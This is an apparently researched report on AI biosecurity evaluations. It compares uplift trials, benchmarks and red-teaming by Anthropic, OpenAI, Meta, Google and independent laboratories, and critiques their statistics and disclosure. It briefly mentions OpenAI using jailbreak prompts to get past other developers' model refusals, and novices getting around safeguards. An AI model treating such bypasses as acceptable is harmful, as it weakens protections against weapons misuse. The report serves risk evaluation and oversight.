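In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic did not list the virology protocol trial among its tests of that model. The trial was the only expert task the company had repeated across several models, and the series therefore ended with Mythos Preview. No published figure shows whether people using Mythos 5 would have come closer to 1.8 critical failures.

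The scenario trial continued in a new form, with five teams of three. Each had a biologist with a doctorate, a person with operational experience and an experienced user of language models. Such a team resembles a serious attacker more closely than a lone biologist does, and it reduces the chance that poor prompting will hide what the model can do. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers who tested the plans closely found critical gaps in every one. All five teams chose the same general class of threat, so the trial provides little evidence about other kinds of plans.

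Anthropic described no internet-only teams in this trial, and the uplift figures were the participants' own impressions. In a parallel chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and a control group of three had only the internet. The company reported significant uplift, mostly at a moderate level. With groups this small, a one-sided test based on the ranking of scores reaches the usual 5% level only if the control participant scores higher in at most two of the 21 possible pairings of a control participant with a model participant.

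In a tabletop exercise with a beneficial purpose, six teams each devised a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with a language-model expert for 16 hours. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

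Anthropic considered this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might substitute for scarce experts, which is what CB-2 is about. The design suits that question better than an ordinary uplift trial because it compares generalists who have the model with the specialists they might replace. But every team had the model, so the trial can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been if no team had had it, or whether they would have been ahead at all.

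The trial was also very small, with three teams of specialists and three of generalists. If both groups were equally good with the model, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with the model having erased the specialists' advantage, but a trial this small could have missed a sizable advantage by chance. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, mainly because of its weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

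### Later models: fewer trials with people

Opus 5 followed in July 2026. Anthropic stated that it ran no expert red-teaming, uplift trials or other evaluations with human participants, because the model was not more capable than Mythos 5. Yet Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests and slightly exceeded it on some. The company cited other evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger, including better results by Mythos 5 when models could learn from earlier attempts at a task.

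Skipping a trial is reasonable for a model that is clearly weaker than one already tested. It is harder to defend when the two are close, because the decision then depends on automated scores to predict how much the model will help people. The Opus 4.6 result had already suggested that such scores may not predict this benefit.

In September, Anthropic made this practice a general rule in the system card for Mythos 5.1. It said it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change the risk assessment. Anthropic had also judged that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, released earlier in the year, did not advance the frontier.

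For Mythos 5.1, the main human evidence came from red-teaming and a second tabletop exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell specialists' work from generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists largely overcome the gap, while specialists keep a modest edge. The two exercises together support that conclusion better than the first alone, because the differences were small and favored different groups.

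Summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a website about its models and safety practices, show the same shift in the autumn (Anthropic, 2026). The company used only automated tests for Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model. The summary for Opus 5.5, the company's strongest general model at the time, cites expert red-teaming and mentions no trial with a control group.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Human testing | Group without the model |
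|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Biology teams, chemists, tabletop exercise, red-teaming | Three chemists |
| Opus 5 | July | None | None |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | September | Tabletop exercise, red-teaming | None reported |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Red-teaming | None mentioned in the summary |
| Haiku 5.5 | October | None | None |

The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, have their own system card, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* refers readers to it for the testing methods. Under the company's policy, a new model no longer necessarily gets a new uplift trial. The last biology trial in this series with a clearly described internet-only control group was for Mythos Preview, and that group had six people.

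### Who should be in the next trial

One argument for testing trained biologists is that they can already do much of the work, so a model has to fill only a few gaps, whereas a novice needs help with nearly everything. If models improve gradually, experts should be the first to reach a dangerous level of ability with a model's help. If a trial tested only novices, their plans could keep failing long after the risk from experts had become serious.

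Experts may also get more out of the same model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 performed at the level of its user's expertise, and that its usefulness fell quickly when people steered it badly. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. In a long protocol with many possible critical failures, catching one more error can help more than a lot of extra information.

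Other evidence makes it unsafe to assume that uplift always grows with training. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought that it helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people may fail to notice mistakes outside their own field. The tabletop exercises also suggest that a model can bring generalists close to the level of specialists. Neither finding is about true novices, since all the generalists had doctorates.

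There are also far more novices than experts. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people have expert training and 10 million have basic training. If a model raised the share of experts capable of an attack from 1% to 2%, it would add 100 capable people. Raising the share of novices from zero to one in 100,000 would add the same number. A trial with ten novices could not detect a change that small, so a run of failed novice plans is weak evidence about the risk from the whole population. This seriously limits novice trials, but the risk they are meant to measure is no less important.

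Anthropic has a more immediate reason to keep testing novices. In its system cards through 2026, it repeats that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1, the threshold based on help to people with basic technical backgrounds. As a precaution, the company treats its models as if they do. It therefore has no recent measurement of novices, the group for which its standard biological safeguards exist, and can't tell whether a small, cheap model such as Haiku 5.5 helps them as much as a large one. Better evidence could show where safeguards are too weak, or where they block legitimate users for little benefit.

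A single trial could address both concerns by giving novices and experts the same task and the same helpful-only model, with a control group for each. Differences in uplift between the cohorts would then reflect their training rather than the model they used. OpenAI's 2024 experiment had nearly this design, but gave its cohorts different versions of GPT-4. Anthropic's novices and experts have had different tasks, rubrics and time limits, so its results cannot show which group gains more from Claude.

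## What OpenAI, Google and Meta tested later, and what developers disclose

About six months after its GPT-4 study, OpenAI published a second trial with human participants. Meta had published one of its own two weeks earlier. Since then, both companies have based their safety claims mainly on automated tests and specialists' judgment, and most of Google's published evidence also comes from these sources.

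### OpenAI's second trial

In August 2024, OpenAI described the new trial in the *GPT-4o System Card*. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. The questions covered the same five stages as before, and Gryphon Scientific again helped write them and their rubrics.

If both cohorts had all three kinds of help, this design fixed the main flaw of the GPT-4 study, which gave each cohort a different version of the model.

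OpenAI rated GPT-4o's biological risk as Low, the lowest level in its framework at the time. A commentator, in a forum post also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, pointed out that OpenAI's chart showed people clearly doing better with the model, which the company had not mentioned. The commentator was also puzzled that novices scored about as well as experts.

Luca Righetti, who later helped write the STREAM reporting standard, gave approximate figures in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, while experts with the internet scored 30–50%. Novices with GPT-4o therefore seem to have done at least as well as experts without it, and their uplift ratio would be between 1.7× (50 ÷ 30) and 3.5× (70 ÷ 20). Anthropic later measured 2.53× for Claude Opus 4, on a different and much longer task, and decided that it could not rule out a dangerous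 level of help.

Chance would rarely produce a gap this wide, even in a small trial. Suppose 6 of 25 novices passed with the internet and 15 of 25 passed with the model. Random assignment alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favor only about 1% of the time.

OpenAI did not say what pass rate would have raised the rating to Medium. It may have kept the rating lower because it reasoned that answering questions about a threat falls far short of creating one. That is a fair argument, but OpenAI did not make it in the card.

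### Comparing o1-preview with experts' answers

One month later, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, and raised its rating for biological threats to Medium. The *o1 System Card* explains that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. This time, much of the evidence came from comparing the model's answers with those of human experts.

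OpenAI recruited 44 biology experts as evaluators. In each comparison, an evaluator saw one answer from a model and one from a human expert, then chose which was more accurate, which was easier to understand, and which would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. OpenAI collected 5,575 comparisons across five versions of its models. The table shows how often the versions without safeguards beat the human answer.

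| Criterion | GPT-4o | o1-mini (a smaller model) | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.5% | 67.4% | 72.4% |
| Ease of understanding | 61.2% | 50.6% | 69.5% |
| Ease of carrying out | 54.1% | 79.6% | 74.3% |

The human answers were a demanding standard because, for each comparison, OpenAI drew one at random from the three highest-scoring answers that experts with internet access had written in the GPT-4o trial. It also adjusted the formatting so that evaluators would not reward a model's style.

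The result is less precise than the number of comparisons makes it look, because the comparisons reused the same human answers many times and so weren't independent. OpenAI seems to have had one question per stage, which would mean at most 15 human answers in all, and a few weak ones could have shifted every win rate. If OpenAI divided the comparisons equally among the five versions, each version had about 1,115. Treating those as independent would give o1-preview's accuracy figure a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is too small.

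This test did not measure uplift, because nobody in it used a model to do a task. Win rates are also relative, so a model can beat an expert 72% of the time even if neither has written a procedure that would work. The evaluators judged how easy the procedures would be to carry out, but did not try them.

OpenAI also gave six biology experts a helpful-only o1-preview for a week. All six found it significantly useful beyond the internet and said it sped up their searches, and two said it supplied information they would not have found online. The experts also reported invented citations and trouble with very long protocols. In its overview of the tests, OpenAI described this exercise as measuring expert performance with and without the model, but the published results are survey answers from people who all had the model.

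### Why the tests did not show that novices gain little

OpenAI also claimed that its o1 models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats", saying that this takes laboratory skills the models cannot replace. The company was developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, but it released o1-preview before it had results. It relied instead on multiple-choice tests. Righetti examined three of them and argued that they did not clearly support OpenAI's claim.

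A multiple-choice test can help rule out a dangerous ability if the test is clearly easier than coaching a novice through laboratory work and the model clearly fails it, because a model that can't do the easier task presumably can't do the harder one. Righetti found that none of the three tests met both conditions.

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding faults in published laboratory protocols) | 74.5%, or 81% for the final version | About 79%, with internet access |
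| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69.1% | Not reported by OpenAI |
| Cloning Scenarios (predicting the results of multi-step DNA experiments) | 39.4% | About 60%, with specialized software |

ProtocolQA is probably easier than real laboratory coaching, but o1-preview did not fail it. The final version did about as well as experts, though OpenAI left that comparison out of its system card. OpenAI gave no human score for the tacit-knowledge test, so readers could not tell whether a score of 69.1% was a failure.

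The following year, OpenAI published the missing expert scores for a test with the same name and description. An expert at the 80th percentile of those with doctorates scored 63%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. If the questions and scoring were comparable, o1-preview had already beaten most individual experts. Righetti had guessed that 69% might match expert performance, and the later figures suggest he was right.

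Cloning Scenarios was the only one of the three tests on which the model clearly trailed experts. It was designed to test whether models can help professional biologists with new research, and experts typically need 10 to 60 minutes per question, so a model could fail it and still be a useful coach for a beginner. OpenAI also gave the model no specialized software and only one attempt at each problem, whereas a person could have worked through the steps with it. Better tools may not have closed the gap, though. When the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models DNA software, it found no clear effect on this test.

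OpenAI also used only 33 questions, so a score of 39.4% means 13 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 56%. Four of the five model versions got exactly the same score, which made Righetti wonder whether the measurement had gone wrong.

Righetti concluded that he could not tell from these tests whether o1-preview made novices dangerous, and he doubted that OpenAI could. He also credited the company with publishing enough for him to make this criticism.

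OpenAI already had more direct evidence about novices from the GPT-4o trial, in which their scores roughly doubled. Righetti noticed that GPT-4o working alone, however, appeared to score close to zero on similar questions in the o1 card. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between the two tests. If it did not, people with the model did far better than either the model alone or people with only the internet, and a model's solo score can badly understate how much it helps people.

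### From ChatGPT Agent to GPT-5.6

By July 2025, OpenAI was treating new models as High capability in biology as a precaution, starting with ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate software for its user. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Several of the automated tests were too easy or too hard to be of much use. On a set of 350 virology questions, every model that OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40%, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low a year earlier. On a harder version of ProtocolQA that required written answers, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 experts with doctorates. OpenAI had previously reported 43% for its o3 model on this test, just above the experts' median, but lowered the figure after removing answers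 that the model could have found online.

ChatGPT Agent and o3 also scored above 20% at each of the five stages on OpenAI's long written questions. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models could pull together information across the whole process, but did not explain why 20% was a meaningful level. By Righetti's reading, novices with only the internet had scored that well in 2024, though a change in marking could mean the scores aren't comparable.

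The rest of the evidence came from seven experts, who each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the model and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could significantly help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgment, and some of the model's errors could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

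These are still opinions about uplift, and a specialist who spots an error at once may find it hard to judge whether a beginner would.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, also tested ChatGPT Agent. The model correctly answered four of ten hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. But on two of SecureBio's other tests, the model apparently changed partway through the testing period and began giving quick answers without its usual searches, so its scores fell. Testers can easily rerun an automated test after a problem like this, but it could ruin a two-day trial with people.

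OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card gives the same reason for precaution, again without definitive evidence about novices. In April 2026, SecureBio had about a week to test early versions of GPT-5.5. They exceeded all its human expert scores on knowledge tests, and their results on practical computer tasks were strong but less conclusive.

OpenAI relied even more heavily on automated evidence for its specialized biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists six evaluations behind the model's High rating, all of them automated. OpenAI published numerical thresholds for two of them, such as 50% correct on a protein test, which it has not done for any human trial. Unlike an ordinary ChatGPT model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gives approved scientists detailed answers to sophisticated biology questions. A trial with experts would be especially useful because they are the model's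 intended users.

OpenAI also treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). For the largest, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses, though people still had to make up for the model's limited judgment. This finding is the staff's own assessment, not a trial result.

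### Meta's trial of Llama 3

Meta published its trial in July 2024 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Participants worked in pairs and had six hours to write a plan for a fictional biological or chemical attack. Both members of a pair were either low-skill, with no formal training, or moderate-skill, with some training and practical experience in science or operations. Some pairs had only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3 with web search, calculation tools, and a library of hundreds of scientific papers.

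Specialists scored each plan at four stages for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. They used a Delphi process, in which experts give their views in rounds and reconsider them after seeing one another's. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either model size, or for either kind of weapon.

Meta's model groups had better tools than OpenAI's GPT-4 participants, whose model could not browse the web. Meta also ran a preliminary study and calculated how many participants it needed, a step that OpenAI had not described. But it published neither the number of pairs nor their scores, so readers cannot tell whether the trial was large enough for its finding of "no significant uplift" to be informative. Working in pairs made the sample smaller, because 40 people, for example, would produce only 20 plans, and each breakdown by model or weapon divided the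 plans further.

The missing figures are more troubling for Llama than they would be for a model such as GPT-4o. Meta lets anyone download Llama's files, so it can't withdraw the model or add safeguards to existing copies if a later study finds a danger. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls good reporting especially critical for such releases because the decision to release is often irreversible.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its model card mentions evaluations, designed by experts, of whether the model could meaningfully help attackers. Meta published no results from these evaluations and did not make clear whether they involved a trial with people.

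### Google and other developers

Google's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models. The scores improve steadily, but the report gives no human scores, so readers cannot tell whether the improvement matters. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added expert scores from other publications. The comparison put Gemini 2.5 Pro at about expert level. It beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test than the model took, which probably makes the model look better by comparison.

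In August 2025, Google reported that a more powerful version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had enough technical knowledge to reach an early-warning level for its chemical and biological threshold. By November, it had judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the threshold itself, because the model's information was accurate and occasionally usable but generally too incomplete to help attackers significantly. A controlled trial would be the most direct way to check this judgment about uplift.

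In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no uplift trials from xAI or from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. OpenAI reported in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the Chinese models Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 all seemed able to answer its written questions across the five stages. OpenAI had to use jailbreak prompts to get round their refusals, and it gave them no web access while its own models could browse. The comparison therefore probably understates what the Chinese models could do.

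### Why companies prefer benchmarks and red-teaming

Cost is probably not the main reason, though it is the most obvious one. OpenAI reportedly paid its experts $100 an hour in 2024. At that rate, wages for a trial in which 200 people work 16 hours each would come to $320,000. Recruitment, vetting, secure facilities and expert grading would add to that cost. The total is large for an academic study but small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

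Time is a more serious constraint. Companies change a model until shortly before its release, and outside testers may have it for only a week. A benchmark can be run many times on each new version and produce a score within hours. For its written questions on o1-preview, OpenAI averaged the results of 200 attempts. A trial needs new participants for each version, because earlier participants have already practiced the task, and the company may have replaced the tested model by the time graders finish marking.

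Trials also spread sensitive knowledge, which is one reason OpenAI limited the size of its first trial. Red-teaming exposes far fewer people to that knowledge, usually specialists who already have it, and automated tests expose almost nobody.

These are good reasons to use cheaper tests first. If a model does badly on an easy benchmark, there is little point in running a human trial. But once models exceed expert scores, as GPT-5.5 did on SecureBio's knowledge tests, these tests can no longer rule out danger or show how much more help the next model would give. Human trials then become more useful, but developers seem to have largely stopped running them.

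Small choices in a benchmark can also hide progress. OpenAI tested o3 on a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Reed and colleagues point out that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on it, which suggested no improvement. On SecureBio's recommended version, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

### What the reporting standard asks

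A shared reporting standard would make such choices easier to see. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which researchers from several organizations published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, sets out 28 criteria for model reports. Version 1 applies only to benchmarks. An appendix gives preliminary guidance for human trials, based on interviews with people who had run them. It asks developers to report:

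- how they chose and designed the task, and whether specialists advised them
- what they meant by a term such as "novice", how they recruited participants, and the participants' age, education and experience
- what size of effect the trial could detect
- what they did to stop participants from breaking the rules or sharing information, and any notable cases of either
- which models participants used, with what safeguards and tools, and what training in AI they received

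The guidance suggests training both groups to use AI. If only the model group gets lessons, the lessons may also teach some biology, and the measured uplift would then include the effect of that teaching.

For random assignment and blind grading in human trials, the guidance refers developers to established rules in medicine, such as CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials. Its own recommendations for human trials don't specifically mention either. Several of the criteria for benchmarks would also suit a human trial with little change, including the exact model version, the agreement between graders, a measure of uncertainty, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

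STREAM illustrates that last item with a fictional developer that tells the British and American government AI institutes, before testing, which results would raise its risk level. One such result is an improvement of at least 30 percentage points among novices. The figure is only an example, but it avoids the problem with Anthropic's 5× limit because it is in percentage points.

STREAM also lets a developer leave a sensitive detail out of its public report if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that body. This exception would suit task content and rubrics, but there seems to be little need for it when reporting the number of participants.

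When Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, they found large gaps even for benchmarks. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's report on Claude 4 met 11 of 23, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. None of the three included an example question or a concrete description of what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Each company could improve its reporting a good deal by copying the others. Google labeled its confidence intervals on the virology test and the others did not, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores that Google left out.

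### What the published trials disclose

Reed and colleagues did not assess human trials. The table below applies six basic questions to the main trials that developers published before the standard came out.

| Trial | Sample size | Random assignment | Blind grading | Uncertainty | Model version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4, January 2024 | 100 people, 25 per group | Yes | Yes | Raw results released | Yes | None set |
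| Anthropic, Claude 3, March 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No scores published | With and without safeguards | 25% more accurate, but ambiguous |
| Meta, Llama 3, July 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No scores published | Both model sizes named | None stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o, August 2024 | Not stated in the text | Yes | Not stated | Not explained in the text | Standard and helpful-only | No figure given |
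| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | ± figures, not explained | Several versions, described separately | 80% average; 2.8× and 5× |
| Anthropic, Claude 4, May 2025 | 8–10 per group | Not stated | Not stated | ± figures, not explained | Without safeguards; early version of Sonnet 4 | 2.8× and 5× |

OpenAI's GPT-4 study is the oldest of these trials and the best documented, and OpenAI published enough for critics to dispute its statistics in detail. The company's GPT-4o trial had a better design and apparently a much larger effect, but it drew far less criticism, perhaps because OpenAI published so little about it. Companies can therefore escape scrutiny by publishing less, which gives them an incentive to do so and is a strong argument for a common disclosure standard.

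Anthropic is the only developer in the table that gave numerical thresholds, but its disclosure is weak on the basic facts of experimental design. It could have described its random assignment and blinding in two sentences without any risk to security.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 count credited only Anthropic, omitting trials that OpenAI and Meta had published the year before. The institute did not state what period the count covered, but it makes more sense as a record of the companies' latest models at the time. If so, it was probably a fair picture of how rare the trials had become, although it is now out of date. Anthropic has since published several more trials, and Amazon, which was not among the seven companies, has published a large one.

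In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI promises to publish high-level findings and methods where this helps public understanding and does not create an information hazard (a risk from the information itself). Its plans for measuring risk include capability evaluations, pilot projects with experts and shared benchmarks, but do not mention uplift trials. If OpenAI does run another uplift trial, it could answer all six questions in the table without describing any step of the task.

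## What laboratory and independent trials say about written tests

Nearly all the company trials scored people's written work. A result such as the 2.53× gain that Anthropic measured for weapon planning with Claude Opus 4 is much weaker evidence about the risk of real attacks if gains on written tasks mostly disappear in the laboratory. Researchers outside the companies have since tested novices using the companies' models on both written and laboratory tasks, with very different results.

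### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest laboratory trial from June to August 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, though half came from biological fields.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to a control group with internet access and 77 to a model group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in language models before being assigned to a group. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the control group, kept graders from knowing which group a sample came from, and preregistered the main outcome.

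Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt a task as often as they liked. Staff gave them goals, equipment and a stock list that included irrelevant materials, but no instructions. The five tasks all used low-risk materials. They were a warm-up, three core tasks that represented the main stages of a longer process, and a final measurement. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

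Four people in the model group and five in the control group did so (p = 0.759). This measure showed no sign of a benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the pass rates for each task.

| Task | Control group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| First core task | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% |
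| Final measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

No single difference was statistically significant, though the one on the first core task came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model group and 63% of the control group passed that task, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But leaving out the others weakens the random assignment, because the model may have affected who kept coming. People with models also finished the first core task about six days sooner.

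The control group had only five successes, so the model group would have needed about 13, or 2.6 times the control group's rate, for a statistically significant result.

Because completion rates were low, Active Site also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that access to the AI models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a moderate reduction, no effect and more than a doubling. Active Site chose this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than a preregistered test. The upper limit also applies to a single task, and gains can multiply over a project with many stages.

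The model group also made more partial progress, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that Active Site tracked. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who drops out early in a task counts as failing every later step, but it makes a small real benefit more likely than none.

Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict this result, and it surprised most of them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. This is another reason to be cautious about the expert opinions that companies often use in place of trials.

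The trial was not fully independent of the AI industry. The Packard Foundation, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up, funded it. The forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Staff from six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also helped with design and operations. However, Active Site published its analysis code, and the analysts did not know who was in which group until they had finalized their analysis plan.

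The trial is not quite a worst case. The models ran without safety classifiers, but they were not necessarily helpful-only models and may still have refused some requests.

### The Los Alamos pilot

OpenAI said in 2024 that it was developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* appears to come from that work. In the study, ten Los Alamos employees with no bench experience attempted a three-day task. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

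On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed all three days. If ChatGPT had made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large in its favor about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. A final chemical analysis did not find the intended product in one person's sample from each group, which left three confirmed successes with ChatGPT and two without.

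Staff also helped people who got stuck, sometimes by working with them on another prompt. This raised the success rate in both groups and made the task a poor test of what either could do without staff help. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift and presented the study as a pilot for the method.

The test's observations are more useful than its scores. In an earlier version, volunteers used ChatGPT with vision and voice, which they found distracting. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. A written test would probably miss this kind of error because the grader can't check the plan against the equipment.

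Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research funds. OpenAI provided access to the models, and two of its employees gave technical assistance. One of them, Tejal Patwardhan, was the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-4 trial.

### Larger gains on written questions

Zhang and colleagues, at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested 57 novices on eight sets of written and computer-based biology tasks. Participants who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

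The 4.16 figure is probably a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), because the study describes its interval as one for an odds ratio. It therefore has to be converted before it can be compared with other trials. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models, an uplift ratio of roughly 3.5×. With a control score of 5%, the interval corresponds to uplift ratios from about 2.4× to 5.3×.

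Novices with models did better than experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On a virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices with only the internet 5.1%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the comparison favors the novices.

The study also depends on fewer people than its total of 57 suggests. Ten people without a science background answered the six sets of written questions, using models for some sets and not for others, in a fixed order. This design removes differences in ability between the groups, but ten people are a small sample of novices. The other 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds, mostly did one computer-based task each.

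Models raised scores on shorter questions but not on the longest task, which took up to 13 hours and was the most like a whole project. On that task, people with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. The organizers had given all participants the most important scientific paper for the task, so there was less left for a model to find. The result suggests that some of the uplift on shorter questions came from quicker access to the right source.

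Scale AI and SecureBio staff ran the study, and its acknowledgments name no outside funder. The researchers needed no special access from developers because participants used models with their ordinary safeguards. About 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting around those safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a similar written result in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts with models had 4.7 times the control group's odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is again a ratio of odds. If 20% of the control group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have, which is 2.7 times the control group's rate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the figure as "almost five times more likely", which overstates the effect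 unless success was rare.

Transformer also quoted the institute's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. That can be consistent with Active Site's result, because some of Active Site's novices succeeded too, including several without a model. The institute has published little of its laboratory research with users, so outsiders can't tell how often its novices would have succeeded with the internet alone.

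### Why the results differ

Both large studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models does not explain the gap. Safeguards do not explain it either, since the written study had more of them and found the larger effect.

The usual explanation is hands-on skill. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, concludes from the two studies that AI is lowering knowledge barriers faster than physical ones. Participants' opinions support this. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

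But the task results don't fit this pattern neatly. Active Site had expected the first core task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the control group passed it, and it showed the clearest benefit from models. The second core task included a planning stage done entirely at a computer, where a language model ought to be most useful, but the model group did slightly worse there.

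Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the conversations and notebooks from that second task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right. By the last attempt, 27 people were using a wrong combination and another four were using the wrong method. Only 29 people could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did.

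The success rate at the physical stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 ÷ 29), compared with the 21% implied by the original count (12 ÷ 56). The models had often given bad advice. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right approach, and they had done equally well at the physical stage, about 25 would have succeeded, or 32% of the model group, against 18% of the control group. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who plan well may also be better at lab work. Still, much of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a lack of knowledge, which a better model could correct.

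Poor use of the models also limited how much they helped. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. In the written study, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49%, while the novices using them scored 25%. Scale AI concluded that risk depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do.

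Active Site found no link between how much people used the models and whether they passed the first core task. This may be because novices who can't recognize wrong answers get more of them when they use a model more. Over the eight weeks, people in the model group came to think the models were less helpful, while people in the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The gap may also be smaller than it appears from the headline figures. The uplift ratio ranges from about 2.4× to 5.3× for the written result and from 0.74× to 2.62× for the pooled laboratory estimate, so the two ranges overlap slightly. The effect is probably larger on written tests, but the laboratory trial was too imprecise to establish how much larger.

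Unlike people answering set questions, Active Site's participants had to work out what to ask, choose materials, and recover from mistakes over several weeks. The laboratory trial was still easier than reality because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they could work on each core task separately.

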